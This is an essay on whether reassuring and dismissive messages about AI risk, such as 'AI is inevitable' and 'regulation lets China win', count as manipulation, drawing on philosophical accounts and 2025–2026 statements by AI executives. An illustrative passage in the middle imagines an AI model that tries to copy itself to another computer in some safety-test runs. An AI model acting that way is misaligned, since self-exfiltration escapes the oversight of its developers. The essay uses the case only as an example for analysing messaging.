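# Manipulation charges against reassuring and dismissive messages about AI risk

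## What a charge of manipulation has to show

Manipulation is influence that works by trickery, concealment or non-coercive pressure instead of by giving good reasons. Philosophers dispute the exact definition, and in politics the word is mostly an accusation. In the public argument over artificial intelligence, people often make this accusation against those who warn of its dangers. Some of the scientists who built the field, some campaign groups and some heads of AI companies say that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction. Their critics object that these warnings are fear-based advocacy, meaning campaigning that uses fear of an AI catastrophe to get the public to accept restrictions.

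Investors, officials, other scientists and often the same companies try to lower concern with reassuring messages that AI risk is small, already handled, or worth running for the benefits. Some also put out dismissive messages, urging people to disregard a warning, often by discrediting whoever gives it. "AI is inevitable", "slow down and China wins", "they are just doomers" and "safety is at our core" are all attempts to influence what the public and its legislators do. Nothing in the ordinary meaning of "manipulation" exempts them from the charge, though they may not deserve it.

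The use of fear is not enough to prove a charge of manipulation. Governments try to frighten people about smoking and about texting while driving, and the philosopher Robert Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, thinks it would be a mistake to call those campaigns manipulative. He also discusses the "Daisy" advertisement from Lyndon Johnson's 1964 presidential campaign, which writers on the subject often treat as a model case of manipulation. In it, a small child counts flowers just before a nuclear explosion, and a voiceover hints that Barry Goldwater would start a war. *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin, 2014) describes officials who want a bill that will strengthen their hold on power. They frighten the public through a friendly press and present the bill as a security measure. They meet little opposition because frightened people give too much weight to anything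 that promises safety. Critics describe AI warnings in similar terms.

Fear is only one of the tactics that people call manipulation. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, begins with ten ways Irving might steer Tonya away from her own choice. The tenth is heightening her fear. The second includes understating the disadvantages of what Irving wants, and two others are making her doubt her own judgment and convincing her that her friends will scorn her. A person who wanted to calm the public about AI could use any of those last three.

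### Four accounts of manipulation

On the trickery account, manipulating someone means inducing a faulty belief, emotion or pattern of attention. Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, pictures a person as having psychological levers for belief, desire and emotion, each with an ideal setting, and a manipulator as someone who tries to push a lever away from that setting. A belief should be true, and it should occupy a person's attention only if it is relevant to the matter at hand. A desire should match what the person thinks there is most reason to do. An emotion should rest on true beliefs, suit the situation, and make things stand out roughly in proportion to how much they matter. In one of his examples, Mary has to cancel a picnic, and Paul, who dislikes her, tries to make Peter angry with her when a little sadness would be appropriate, which he can do without saying anything false.

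Claudia Mills and Robert Goodin offer related definitions. Mills held that a manipulator knowingly passes off bad reasons as good ones. Under Goodin's 1980 test, interference is manipulative if it is deceptive and runs against the target's "putative will," meaning the decision the target would have made without it. This test has trouble with the Daisy advertisement because, as Noggle points out, it is hard to find anything deceptive in the ad's appeal to fear. The lever version can at least be applied to the ad, by asking whether voters ended up more afraid of Goldwater than the facts warranted.

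The best-known counterexamples are cases of open pressure. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk imagines a terrible cook who tells his wife that he will hurt himself unless she eats his lunch. This still looks like manipulation, even though she acquires no false belief and her alarm is reasonable if he means it.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum argue that what is wrong with manipulation is concealment. On their covert influence account, to manipulate people is to influence them in ways they are not aware of and could not easily notice. Their paper *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* applies this account to online systems that target weaknesses in how people decide. Gorin gives the example of a doctor who does not want to give a scarce treatment to a very old patient. He tells her, truthfully, that 10 per cent of those treated do not survive, and she declines. She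 would have insisted on the treatment if he had said that 90 per cent survive, but she has no idea that the wording determined her choice.

The guilt trip is the standard objection to the view that manipulation must be hidden. Its targets usually know what is happening, and it works anyway. Klenk therefore concludes in *(Online) Manipulation* that manipulation is sometimes hidden and sometimes not. Radim Bělohrad's variant, which the Stanford Encyclopedia discusses, requires only that the manipulator's intention be hidden. It fits political advertising rather well, because viewers know that an advertisement is trying to persuade them but may not know who wants them persuaded, or why. It fits nagging poorly, because a teenager who nags for a phone makes no secret of wanting one.

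The pressure account starts from cases such as nagging and guilt trips. It holds that pressure short of coercion, such as making someone feel guilty or scorned, is enough to make influence manipulative. The doctoral thesis *Manipulation and Influence* gives the example of Percy, who buys Sarah a drink although she is cutting down for her health, then acts hurt and calls her a spoilsport when she refuses. She can still say no, but he has made it more unpleasant. The account doesn't cover a purely misleading hint, which puts no pressure on anyone, so most of its defenders claim only that pressure is sufficient for manipulation and leave room for other kinds.

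Even that counts too much as manipulation. In the same thesis's example, an offer of £100 to paint a fence changes what refusing costs you, but it is an ordinary job offer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, making Tonya feel guilty may not be manipulative at all if what she prefers is seriously immoral. Something similar presumably goes for scorn, since a ridiculous argument about AI, for or against, may deserve some ridicule.

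Michael Klenk's own proposal, the indifference account, responds to a different difficulty: manipulators can use perfectly good arguments. In a case from Gorin, a candidate called Green cares only about global warming. She adopts whatever other policies are popular, argues for them soundly, wins, and then brings in emissions rules that most of her voters oppose. They had good reasons for their votes, but she still seems to have manipulated them. Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, therefore argues that manipulators lack concern for whether their method shows the audience any real reasons. They choose it because it works. In an earlier manuscript, he asks whether the speaker would have chosen a different method if this one had not revealed any reasons. Someone engaged in honest persuasion would have. He likens manipulation to bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, which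 is talk without regard for whether it is true. He used to call the manipulator "careless" but dropped the word because it suggested laziness, and many manipulators plan with great care.

This covers the cook, the doctor and candidate Green, but it may cover too much. Klenk himself says it remains a challenge to keep the category from becoming too broad, particularly for generative AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia uses the example of someone who wears a good suit to a job interview against a different theory, but it seems to be a problem here as well. The applicant chose the suit because suits work, and hardly anyone would call that manipulation. Klenk's account is less demanding in another respect. A marketer who puts up a poster setting out the actual benefits of a medicine can avoid manipulation without caring about the passers-by at all, as long as the poster gives them reasons.

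### Too little fear

People who accuse AI campaigners of fear-mongering are, in effect, relying on the trickery account. They think the campaigners have made the public more frightened than the evidence warrants. The account applies equally to reassurance. Noggle's rule is that fear and other negative emotions suit someone who wants something to be the case and believes that it isn't, or probably won't be, while hope and happiness suit someone who believes that it is, or probably will be. In both cases the belief should also be true. Most of his examples of misplaced emotion are unpleasant ones such as jealousy and anger, but he includes happiness about something that turns out to be false. Calm about a serious danger is misplaced under the same rule.

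His point about attention supports the same conclusion. He writes that fear makes us pay attention to the tornado coming our way. Someone who talks a neighbour out of that fear while the tornado approaches has moved the lever as far from its proper setting as someone who invents a tornado. The first person may do this without saying anything false, by leaving out the tornado and dwelling on how sturdy the house is. Noggle counts deliberate omission as manipulation, and gives the example of a charity that collects for a good cause without mentioning how much of the money goes on salaries.

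Goodin's definition requires manipulation to bend people away from what they would otherwise have done. I don't think this exempts reassuring messages, even if most people would otherwise have done nothing about AI, because Goodin's wording compares what people do with what they would have decided had the message never reached them. Someone who had read a warning and was about to write to a legislator, but drops the idea because of a soothing advertisement, has changed course just as much as someone who writes because of an alarming one.

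This does not make the two sides equally guilty. How much fear is appropriate depends on how large the danger is, and experts disagree about that. Noggle admits that no settled criteria determine which emotion fits a situation, and that reasonable people may differ over whether to hope or worry. This makes a claim of certainty, in either direction, much easier to fault than a tentative view.

### Sincere speakers

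If the head of an AI company tells the public not to worry about AI risk, and she believes this but is wrong, has she manipulated anyone?

The answer depends on whose standard counts. For Mills and Noggle, a manipulator tries to move people away from what the manipulator takes to be true, relevant or appropriate, so the sincere executive is not manipulating anyone. Jason Hanna prefers an objective standard, under which she is, because the belief or emotion she induces is in fact faulty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Anne Barnhill holds that ordinary usage is inconsistent on this point.

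Noggle defends the speaker's standard partly by comparing manipulation to lying. An eccentric who sincerely preaches that the earth is flat does not lie, and it would be odd if he could manipulate people just by telling them what he believes. Noggle's other argument is practical. A rule against manipulation is of little use if people cannot tell when they are breaking it, and speakers can be sure only of their own view of the matter. By the same reasoning, a sincere campaigner whose predictions of catastrophe turn out to be wrong is not a manipulator, though both the campaigner and the eccentric can still be criticized on other grounds. Noggle's hardest example is the sincere racist who stirs up racial fear. He is not a manipulator on this view, but he may well be worse than someone who only pretends to hold those beliefs.

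Sincerity about the conclusion is also a weaker defence than it looks, because someone who sincerely wants an audience to reach a conclusion can still be unscrupulous about how they persuade it. Marcia Baron argues that intending to get one's way while being reckless about the means is enough for manipulation, and Klenk's account has much the same result. The political theorist Keith Dowding's conditions for honest persuasion, which Noggle sets out, may be the most useful version for politics. Speakers should offer the reasons that convinced them, and should stir up only emotions that they feel themselves, on the same grounds. A politician who fears that immigrants will vote for the other party, but talks to voters about crime, breaks this rule even though the fear is real. So would a company that opposed a safety law because of what it would cost but told the public it was worried about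 cancer patients, or a campaigner who feared extinction but talked only about jobs because jobs did better in the polls.

All of this is hard to establish from outside. To know whether Smith manipulated Jones into anger, Noggle says, you would need to know how angry Smith thought Jones ought to be and already was, and what effect Smith expected to have. He concludes that we would do better to encourage people to examine their own consciences than to blame others, which is hard to reconcile with making this charge in public. Organisations are harder to judge, because dozens of people may work on one advertisement and it isn't obvious whose beliefs matter. It is sensible to separate the charge against a message from the charge against its speaker. The text of a message and the facts about who paid for it can show that the message is manipulative, but showing that a particular speaker is a manipulator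 takes evidence of what that speaker believed, such as an internal memo that contradicts the public statement.

It also helps to distinguish manipulation from lying, honest error and being wrong. To lie is to assert what you do not believe in order to make someone else believe it. Noggle treats lying as one form of manipulation among several; Iago, for example, destroys Othello largely with hints and a misplaced handkerchief. In an honest error, the speaker believes the claim and gives the reasons that really persuaded them. Whether a claim is wrong does not settle how the speaker behaved, since a careful forecast can fail and a manipulator can lead people to the truth. Gorin imagines someone who gives you two months of sound advice purely so that you will believe a lie at the end of it. You are being manipulated throughout, even while the advice is good. So showing that a reassurance was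 false does not show that it was manipulative, and a warning can be manipulative even if it comes true.

Proving the charge doesn't settle whether the speaker acted wrongly, either. Few philosophers hold that manipulation is always wrong on balance. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of an interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. Someone who believes that AI may kill everyone could similarly excuse manipulation as a way to save lives, and so could someone who believes that slowing AI down will lead to deaths. Using this excuse would concede the charge.

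### The five questions

No single account of manipulation handles every case. Felicia Ackerman and Shlomo Cohen both deny that any set of necessary and sufficient conditions will capture manipulation, and Cohen sees a continuum with no sharp boundary. Barnhill recommends identifying the feature of a message that prompted the complaint and asking whether that feature is objectionable. Each of the accounts above supplies at least one such feature, and together they yield five questions to ask about any message.

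1. Is it false or misleadingly incomplete? This is the core of the trickery account. "Incomplete" needs care, because every argument leaves something out, and Mills held, as *Manipulation and Influence* reports, that people are not generally obliged to present every relevant reason for and against. An omission becomes misleading when the missing fact would change what the stated facts appear to show.
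2. Does the emotion fit the evidence? This is Noggle's norm, and it applies to calm and amusement as much as to fear.
3. Is the source or aim hidden? The covert influence account and Bělohrad's variant both point here.
4. Does it penalise dissent? This comes from the pressure account, with the proviso that some scorn and some guilt are deserved.
5. Does it offer reasons that the audience can check? Outsiders can't see whether a speaker cared about giving reasons, which is what matters to Klenk, but they can see whether the speaker gave any. Gorin's cases are a warning not to rest too much on a good answer.

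These questions have no overall pass mark, so if a message does badly on only one of them, the fair complaint is about that one problem.

To see how the questions work, suppose a developer publishes the results of a safety test. The testers told an AI model to protect its goal at any cost, and in 4 of 100 runs it tried to copy itself to another computer. Nobody yet knows why it did so in those four. A legislature is considering a bill to require outside testing, and two leaflets arrive in the post.

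The alarming leaflet carries the name Parents for Tomorrow, and a firm that sells safety audits paid for it. It reads, "An AI has already tried to escape. The next one will get out. If you can sleep tonight, you don't love your children enough. Back the bill."

The developer paid for the calming leaflet, which carries the name Families for Progress. It reads, "In 96 of 100 tests, the AI made no attempt to escape. There is nothing to worry about. Only people who have seen too many films lose sleep over this. Stop the bill."

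| Question | Alarming leaflet | Calming leaflet |
|---|---|---|
| False or misleadingly incomplete? | Omits the testers' instruction and the 96 uneventful runs; states a guess about the next model as fact | Omits what happened in the other four runs |
| Does the emotion fit? | Terror, on evidence that supports concern | Complete ease, on the same evidence |
| Source or aim hidden? | Yes, an audit firm behind a parents' group | Yes, the developer behind a families' group |
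| Penalises dissent? | Yes, by guilt | Yes, by ridicule |
| Reasons the audience can check? | No, it does not identify the test | No, it gives figures but does not identify the test |

Both leaflets start from something true, and the calming one does what Gorin's doctor did when he chose which of two accurate percentages to mention. Neither would be hard to fix. A campaigner could name the test, give both figures and the instruction, say who was paying, and argue that four unexplained attempts are reason enough for outside testing. The developer could disclose the same information in its own name and argue that its existing tests had caught the problem and that the bill would add little. They would still disagree about the bill, but neither message would give much ground for a charge of manipulation.

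The leaflets also illustrate the swap test, in which a reader reverses a message's direction, from alarm to calm or the other way round, keeps its method, and checks whether the verdict changes. This is useful because people judge their opponents' tactics more harshly than their own side's. Someone who finds the parents' leaflet disgraceful but the families' leaflet only a bit cheeky needs to justify the difference.

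A verdict that changes when a message's direction is swapped may have an explanation. Noggle observes that the same activity can be manipulation in one setting and good counsel in another, depending on whether the speaker means to move people away from the right state of mind or towards it. If a real tornado is on the way, frightening a neighbour is not equivalent to soothing him, and it would be correct to judge the two differently. What the swap test shows therefore depends on the charge. Concealed funding and undeserved ridicule are equally bad in either direction, so a verdict on them should stay the same. A verdict about falsehood, or about whether an emotion fits, may properly change, but whoever changes it has to point to the evidence about the danger that justifies the change.

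## The claim that advanced AI is inevitable

Developers have been telling the public for years that advanced AI is coming whatever anyone decides. Unlike most reassuring messages, this claim doesn't have to make the danger look small, because someone can accept that AI may end in catastrophe and still conclude that nobody can do anything about it.

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) quotes a March 2021 essay in which Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, called the coming future both "unimaginably great" and "unstoppable." The founders of Mechanize, a start-up that works on automating whole jobs, went further in *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), published on 6 October 2025. They wrote that our "only real choice" is between speeding up the automation of work and leaving somebody else to begin it. They end with a job advertisement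 that asks readers whether they want to "help accelerate the inevitable."

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, published *The Adolescence of Technology* on 26 January 2026. It is mostly about the dangers of AI, but near the end he writes that "the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing the technology is fundamentally untenable," and that AI was probably inevitable from the instant humanity invented the transistor.

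### A forecast, a point about lone actors, and advice

People who call advanced AI inevitable may mean any of three things. They may be predicting that somebody will build it. They may mean that no single company or country can prevent this by holding back, because others would continue. Or they may be advising against trying to stop or slow AI.

Fishing is a simpler case. If a hundred boats are emptying a lake, any one owner can truthfully say that the fish will disappear whether or not his boat stays in harbour. If he knows that the owners never agree on anything, he can also soundly predict that the fish will disappear. But he has not shown that the owners should give up on a catch limit. For that he would have to argue that a limit would fail, perhaps because nobody could catch the cheats, or that it would cost more than the fish are worth. If he goes straight from "my boat makes no difference"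 to "there is no point in trying," he has not considered whether a catch limit could save the fish.

Barnett and colleagues make this jump in their opening paragraphs, where they present only two options, building the technology or letting someone else build it. Much of their evidence concerns independent inventors. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult, working an ocean apart, discovered the same way of smelting aluminium. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Barnett and colleagues estimate that the computing power needed to train GPT-4 became available only around 2020. OpenAI trained the model two years later. These examples are good evidence that if one inventor doesn't build a technology, another will, but they are much weaker evidence about what happens when inventors and governments agree to hold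 back, because none of these inventors tried to.

The essay does discuss attempts at restraint. Barnett and colleagues argue that nuclear power was easy to restrict because coal, oil and gas do nearly the same job. They think nuclear weapons are a better comparison, since many countries built them despite international efforts to limit their spread. They also mention Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery, which smugglers evaded, and the American attempt to restrict encryption in the 1990s, which collapsed within five years. They concede that human cloning looks like a counterexample, but they say it would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage, so one generation of abstaining proves little. They conclude that attempts to prevent a technology fail when it offers quick and overwhelming advantages.

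This is a serious argument, and it partly fills the gap. But the nuclear example is weaker than they suggest, because only nine states have the bomb. They also accept that people may be able to delay such a technology or regulate its use. If so, there are real choices besides hastening AI and waiting for others to build it. They argue separately that delay would be a mistake because automation will bring cures and abundance, but that argument doesn't depend on inevitability.

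The Cosmos Institute, a nonprofit concerned with philosophy and AI, published a rebuttal of the essay. It objects that Barnett and colleagues use inevitability to excuse people who choose to accelerate harmful technologies, and that societies have steered technology before. Kulveit, in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, grants that humanity is not very good at acting together now, but complains that the essay ignores that it could get better.

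Amodei does consider joint restraint. He argues that if every company in the democratic countries slowed down, by agreement or by law, authoritarian countries would keep going. He then recommends denying those countries advanced chips, which would give the democracies a few years to build AI more carefully under common legal rules. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, thought the remedies were a better reason to read the essay than the warnings. Amodei's language about stopping AI is as sweeping as anyone's, but he argues for the step that Barnett and colleagues skip at the start, and he doesn't advise anyone to give up.

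### How writers make AI seem inevitable

Mark Fisher and John Severini, of the government department at Georgetown University, traced the history of the idea. They read prominent authors closely, from the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge to Altman, compared them with the sceptics, and asked what each side had to assume. They focused on whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses people across a range of tasks, will transform society. They call those who think it certainly will "strong transformationalists" and those who think it probably will weak transformationalists.

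Vinge set the pattern in 1983, when he declared that a technological "singularity," a point beyond which human life as we know it could not continue, was bound to come. He added that nobody could yet predict how it would happen, and that this was not important. Ten years later he named three mechanisms: accelerating technology, an explosion of machine intelligence, and the human desire for competitive advantage. The inventor Ray Kurzweil tried to turn the forecast into a law. He accepts that any one technology grows quickly and then levels off in an S-shaped curve, but he claims that each new technology takes over with a steeper curve, so progress as a whole stays exponential. He extends this pattern back to the Big Bang and calls the singularity our "destiny."

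Later writers mostly dropped the cosmic language. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom relied on surveys of experts instead, and treated the outcome as likely rather than certain. Fisher and Severini doubt that this escapes the problem. The more recent survey had a response rate of 31 per cent, and about 68 per cent of respondents came from conferences the pollsters had run, so people who already took AGI seriously were probably overrepresented. In *The Coming Wave* (2023), Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, attributes exponential growth variously to demand, falling costs and executives' incentives. Fisher and Severini think he ends up treating "technology" as a thing with a fate of its own.

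They conclude that anyone who believes AGI is coming has to assume that intelligence need not be biological, that long-run historical patterns will hold, and that technology will keep growing exponentially. Calling AGI inevitable requires certainty about all three, which they think is closer to faith than to science. They also criticise sceptics such as Theodore Modis, who prefers S-curves to exponentials and estimated in 2005 that internet use would level off at around 72 per cent, though it has since passed 90 per cent in the United States.

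Fisher and Severini chose which authors to examine, so their study can't show how common this kind of reasoning is. Some of the sceptical evidence they cite is also out of date. They report economists' worry that AI trained on human behaviour would only replicate it, but in January 2026 Amodei wrote that AI models were beginning to make progress on unsolved mathematical problems. Forecasts of rapid progress in AI capabilities have a good record so far. Predicting whether AI development will be restrained is a different task, however, because trends in computing power don't show whether governments will sign a treaty.

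In *AI as "Unstoppable" and Other Inevitability Narratives in Tech*, Tacheva, Appedu and Wright (2024) examined a much wider range of material, more than 1,200 items in all, including company statements, academic papers, policy briefs, media stories and online posts. They combined literary criticism and quantitative methods with critical discourse analysis, which studies how language and power affect each other. They observe that both supporters and critics describe AI as unstoppable, and that the "someone else" who will supposedly build it if we don't is usually an enemy nation. Their main finding is that this way of talking limits what people can imagine doing about AI.

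They don't report how many of the items contained an inevitability claim. The texts alone can't show how they affected readers, so the finding about imagination is an interpretation, not a measurement. They are also advocates who support a growing call for "AI abolition." Their remark about critics is still useful because it suggests that the claim of inevitability is more than a sales pitch.

*The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) compares two essays from autumn 2024, a confident one by Altman of about 1,000 words and a hedged one by Amodei of about 10,000. Despite the difference in style, both essays present AGI as historically inevitable and the writer's own kind of company as indispensable to making it go well. A reader who accepts both points has a reason to want these companies to hurry.

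### A forecast that helps to make itself true

A forecast about what companies and governments will do can change what they do because they read it, whereas a weather forecast has no effect on the rain.

Suppose that two AI companies must each decide whether to build a dangerous system now or wait until they can make it safe. In this invented example, each gets 3 if both wait and 1 if both build. If only one builds, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. Let *p* be the probability that the rival waits. Waiting is then worth 3*p* on average, and building is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = *p* + 1, so waiting is better whenever *p* is more than one half. A company that thinks its rival is 60 per cent likely to wait will therefore wait too. If an essay lowers that estimate to 40 per cent, the company will build. The rival reads the same essay and builds too, so the forecast comes true, although both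 companies would have done better if both had waited.

The result depends on the payoffs. If building alone is worth 4, perhaps because the winner takes the whole market, then building is worth 3*p* + 1, which is more than the 3*p* from holding back, whatever *p* is. Optimism about the rival then gives a company no reason to hold back, and the companies need an agreement with penalties for breaking it. Much of the disagreement about inevitability is about which of these two situations the AI companies are in.

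Fisher and Severini think that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors came to believe that it was. They infer this from the logic of competition, following Vinge, and do not measure the effect of belief.

The forecast may also work by influencing investors. In *The inevitability fetish*, jodi7768 argues that inevitability is essential to fundraising because companies are asking for billions to develop a technology whose uses are still unclear. wolajacy (2026), who opposes pausing AI, supports part of this argument in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, writing that short-run progress depends on investment, which depends on momentum and the mood of the market. wolajacy concludes that a pause would probably cause an "AI winter," a long slump in funding and progress, and that humanity might never build superintelligence, meaning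 AI far more capable than people. wolajacy therefore evidently doesn't think superintelligence is inevitable.

Early in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei calls the idea that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief." A campaigner who tells people that AI is certain to kill them gives them little reason to try to prevent it. Under the swap test, a claim that nobody can slow AI down deserves the same suspicion, because it also discourages effort.

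### The case for the defence

Competition does put a company that holds back alone at a disadvantage. A company that stops may lose its customers and its best researchers, and by Amodei's account its rivals would build the same systems nearly as fast. It would also lose influence over them. Amodei hopes to start what he calls a "Race to the Top," in which other companies copy Anthropic's safety practices to compete for staff and customers, and he says this works better if Anthropic is among the leading companies. An executive who tells her critics that quitting would achieve nothing may be describing her position accurately.

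Many speakers also believe the forecast. Vinge made it in 1983, long before anyone was raising billions to build AGI. Barnett and colleagues appear to have built a company around it. On Noggle's view, sincere speakers like these are not manipulators, even if they are wrong.

Some of the people who fear AI most make much the same claim. Cecile (2026), in *AI sucks. Hating it is not enough*, expects terrible harm from AI but writes that people cannot uninvent it or boycott it out of existence, and can barely regulate it in any way that matters. She knows this is close to what she has heard from AI's boosters, "AI is inevitable; get on board or get left behind," but she wants people to fight over what happens next, and to adapt to AI without necessarily adopting it. She would have no reason to make the claim if it were only a trick for keeping the public calm.

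### November 2026

On 30 November 2026 the heads of both companies published statements that are hard to reconcile with the strongest versions of the claim. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable." But he says the world needs to slow down enough to get through this period safely, and he asks for legislation that includes speed limits on AI development.

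Anthropic had already delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to the key passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend, and to better protect the finished model from theft. Amodei says that no safety incident prompted the decision. He calls six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

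In January, Amodei had called a substantial slowdown of the technology untenable. The two positions are compatible if everything he now proposes counts as the "slight moderation" he allowed for then, though this is a stretch. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the November essay follows one from September that called for a slowdown. Anyone who took his January statement as advice would have given up on a slowdown about eight months before he began to campaign for one.

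Altman's language has changed more. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which he signed with the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposes that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may outstrip people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the companies would need safeguards before each step up. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes Altman and Brockman as saying they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. They think every leading AI company should be willing to make the same commitment. If they mean this, they must think not building superintelligence is an option.

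The plan is only a proposal. In the same statement they call it imperative to keep building smarter AI, and Faisal reports that the limits could loosen as confidence in safety techniques grows. Downes (2026), in a comment also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses the plan as a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

The best evidence for the defence comes from people who want AI development to pause. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the effect of Anthropic's six-week delay, during which the company's other research continues. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, although the group thinks this is a slight underestimate. Someone who thinks that one company's restraint achieves nothing would have predicted roughly this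 result. Lifland and his colleagues have some reason to understate the effect of a small measure, since they are arguing for much larger ones, but they have no reason to make restraint in general look useless.

Their model gives longer delays for a "waiting period," during which a company may not use a new model to help develop later ones. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait. Keeping this up throughout the period of very rapid progress that the group expects would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei suggests that the law should require 60 to 90 days. If such a rule began in January 2027 and covered every improvement to a model, which is a generous assumption, the delays would be about 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively. All of these figures are medians of very wide ranges.

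So the defence is right that a short delay to one company's training run achieves almost nothing, but it doesn't follow that a rule binding every company would achieve almost nothing too. Lifland thinks even several months would be far too little. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which would probably require a deal with China.

### The five questions

The claim that somebody will build advanced AI is neither false nor misleading as a forecast if the speaker admits some doubt, as Amodei does with "probably." It becomes misleadingly incomplete when a speaker turns it into advice and leaves out joint restraint. Barnett and colleagues' "only real choice" is incomplete in this way. Amodei's January passage is not, although "fundamentally untenable" was too strong a description of something he was recommending by the autumn.

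People usually feel resigned to what they believe is inevitable. By Noggle's norms, resignation fits only if effort is useless, and the evidence supports something milder, such as pessimism about what one company can do alone. Barnett and colleagues want their readers to be glad instead. Whether gladness fits depends on how well automation turns out, not on whether anyone can prevent it.

Readers can see who is behind each essay. Barnett and colleagues advertise job openings at the bottom of the page, and Amodei writes under his own name about his own company. The suspicion that some executives talk about inevitability mainly to raise money may be correct, but neither essay proves it.

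The claim that advanced AI is inevitable usually puts little pressure on people who disagree. The exception is "Get on board or get left behind," which is a threat to anyone who hesitates. It may be fair career advice for a programmer, but it doesn't give a legislator a reason to vote against a safety rule.

Barnett and colleagues give reasons that their audience can check, since anyone can look up Hall and Héroult or the American fight over encryption. But Candidate Green also gave her voters sound arguments, so a reader still has to ask what purpose the arguments serve. The slogan "AI is inevitable" contains nothing to check, though a listener can ask whether the speaker means that one company could not stop AI or that all companies together could not.

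## The warning that regulation lets China win

People who call advanced AI inevitable say that if we don't build it, somebody else will, and in American politics that usually means China. Race framing presents AI policy as a contest with China that the United States would lose by regulating. American companies and officials have used this framing for almost a decade. It is a convenient reply to proposed safety rules because the speaker doesn't have to show that AI is safe.

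### From 2017 to 2026

*When the Chips are Down* (2026), by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Snell and Hashim, traces how the technology industry has used the idea of a race to seek export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. One of the four also wrote *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a companion article in Transformer that draws heavily on the paper. The article argues that companies have used the race to justify a long and changing list of requests, and that the race story gets China's actual priorities wrong.

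Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a foundation that focuses on global catastrophic risks. The foundation also funds the centre where the article's author is a resident journalist, and Hashim is Transformer's editor. A reader might suspect a bias towards regulation because of these ties, but the article names two research institutes that Open Philanthropy itself supported, RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, among the groups that seem to have persuaded the Biden administration that it was in a race.

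The American worry dates from 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Also in 2017, according to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch."

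In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, used competition with China as an argument against regulation. He was testifying to the Senate after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained millions of users' data. He warned the senators that if they held back American work on technologies like facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors." Chinese security agencies have used facial recognition to watch people in Xinjiang, so it isn't obvious that Americans wanted to keep up with China in this technology.

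Under Joe Biden, the same fear mostly supported restrictions on China. His administration limited Chinese access to advanced chips in October 2022, partly because officials believed that whichever country reached AGI first would dominate permanently. Donald Trump's administration also saw AI as a race with China but reversed much of Biden's policy. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said that winning meant getting the world to run on American technology, and the chipmaker Nvidia agrees. That view supports selling chips abroad.

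Meanwhile, companies and investors cited competition with China to oppose particular laws. In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, which would have required AI companies to test their most powerful models for safety before release. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website, stopsb1047.com, that urged Californians to contact their assembly members, saying the bill would "let China take the lead on AI." In 2025 the American Edge Project, a Meta-funded advocacy group, ran Facebook and television advertisements about protecting "America's competitive edge." Its chief executive argued that a patchwork of state laws would "give China an opportunity to surge ahead." By 2026 super PACs and paid influencers were spreading much the same warning.

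OpenAI sent the White House its suggestions for a national AI Action Plan in March 2025. Transformer counts more than 30 mentions of China, which comes up in all the policy proposals, including those for faster data-centre construction and looser copyright rules on training data. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, quotes the submission's warning about "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030." He also writes that supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI regulation told Congress that America would otherwise lose the race. Congress did not enact the ban.

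On 21 May 2026 Trump called off the signing of an executive order on AI a few hours before the ceremony. The draft was expected to set up a voluntary scheme for the government to look at new models before release, according to Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026). *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* (Binkley and O'Brien, 2026) quotes him as saying "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," and reports that he didn't want to get in the way of that lead. Some of Nextgov's sources said instead that the signing was postponed because several chief executives couldn't come. By 2 June, less than two weeks later, Trump had signed an order after all. It asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release, according to *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's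 stance* (Cameron, 2026).

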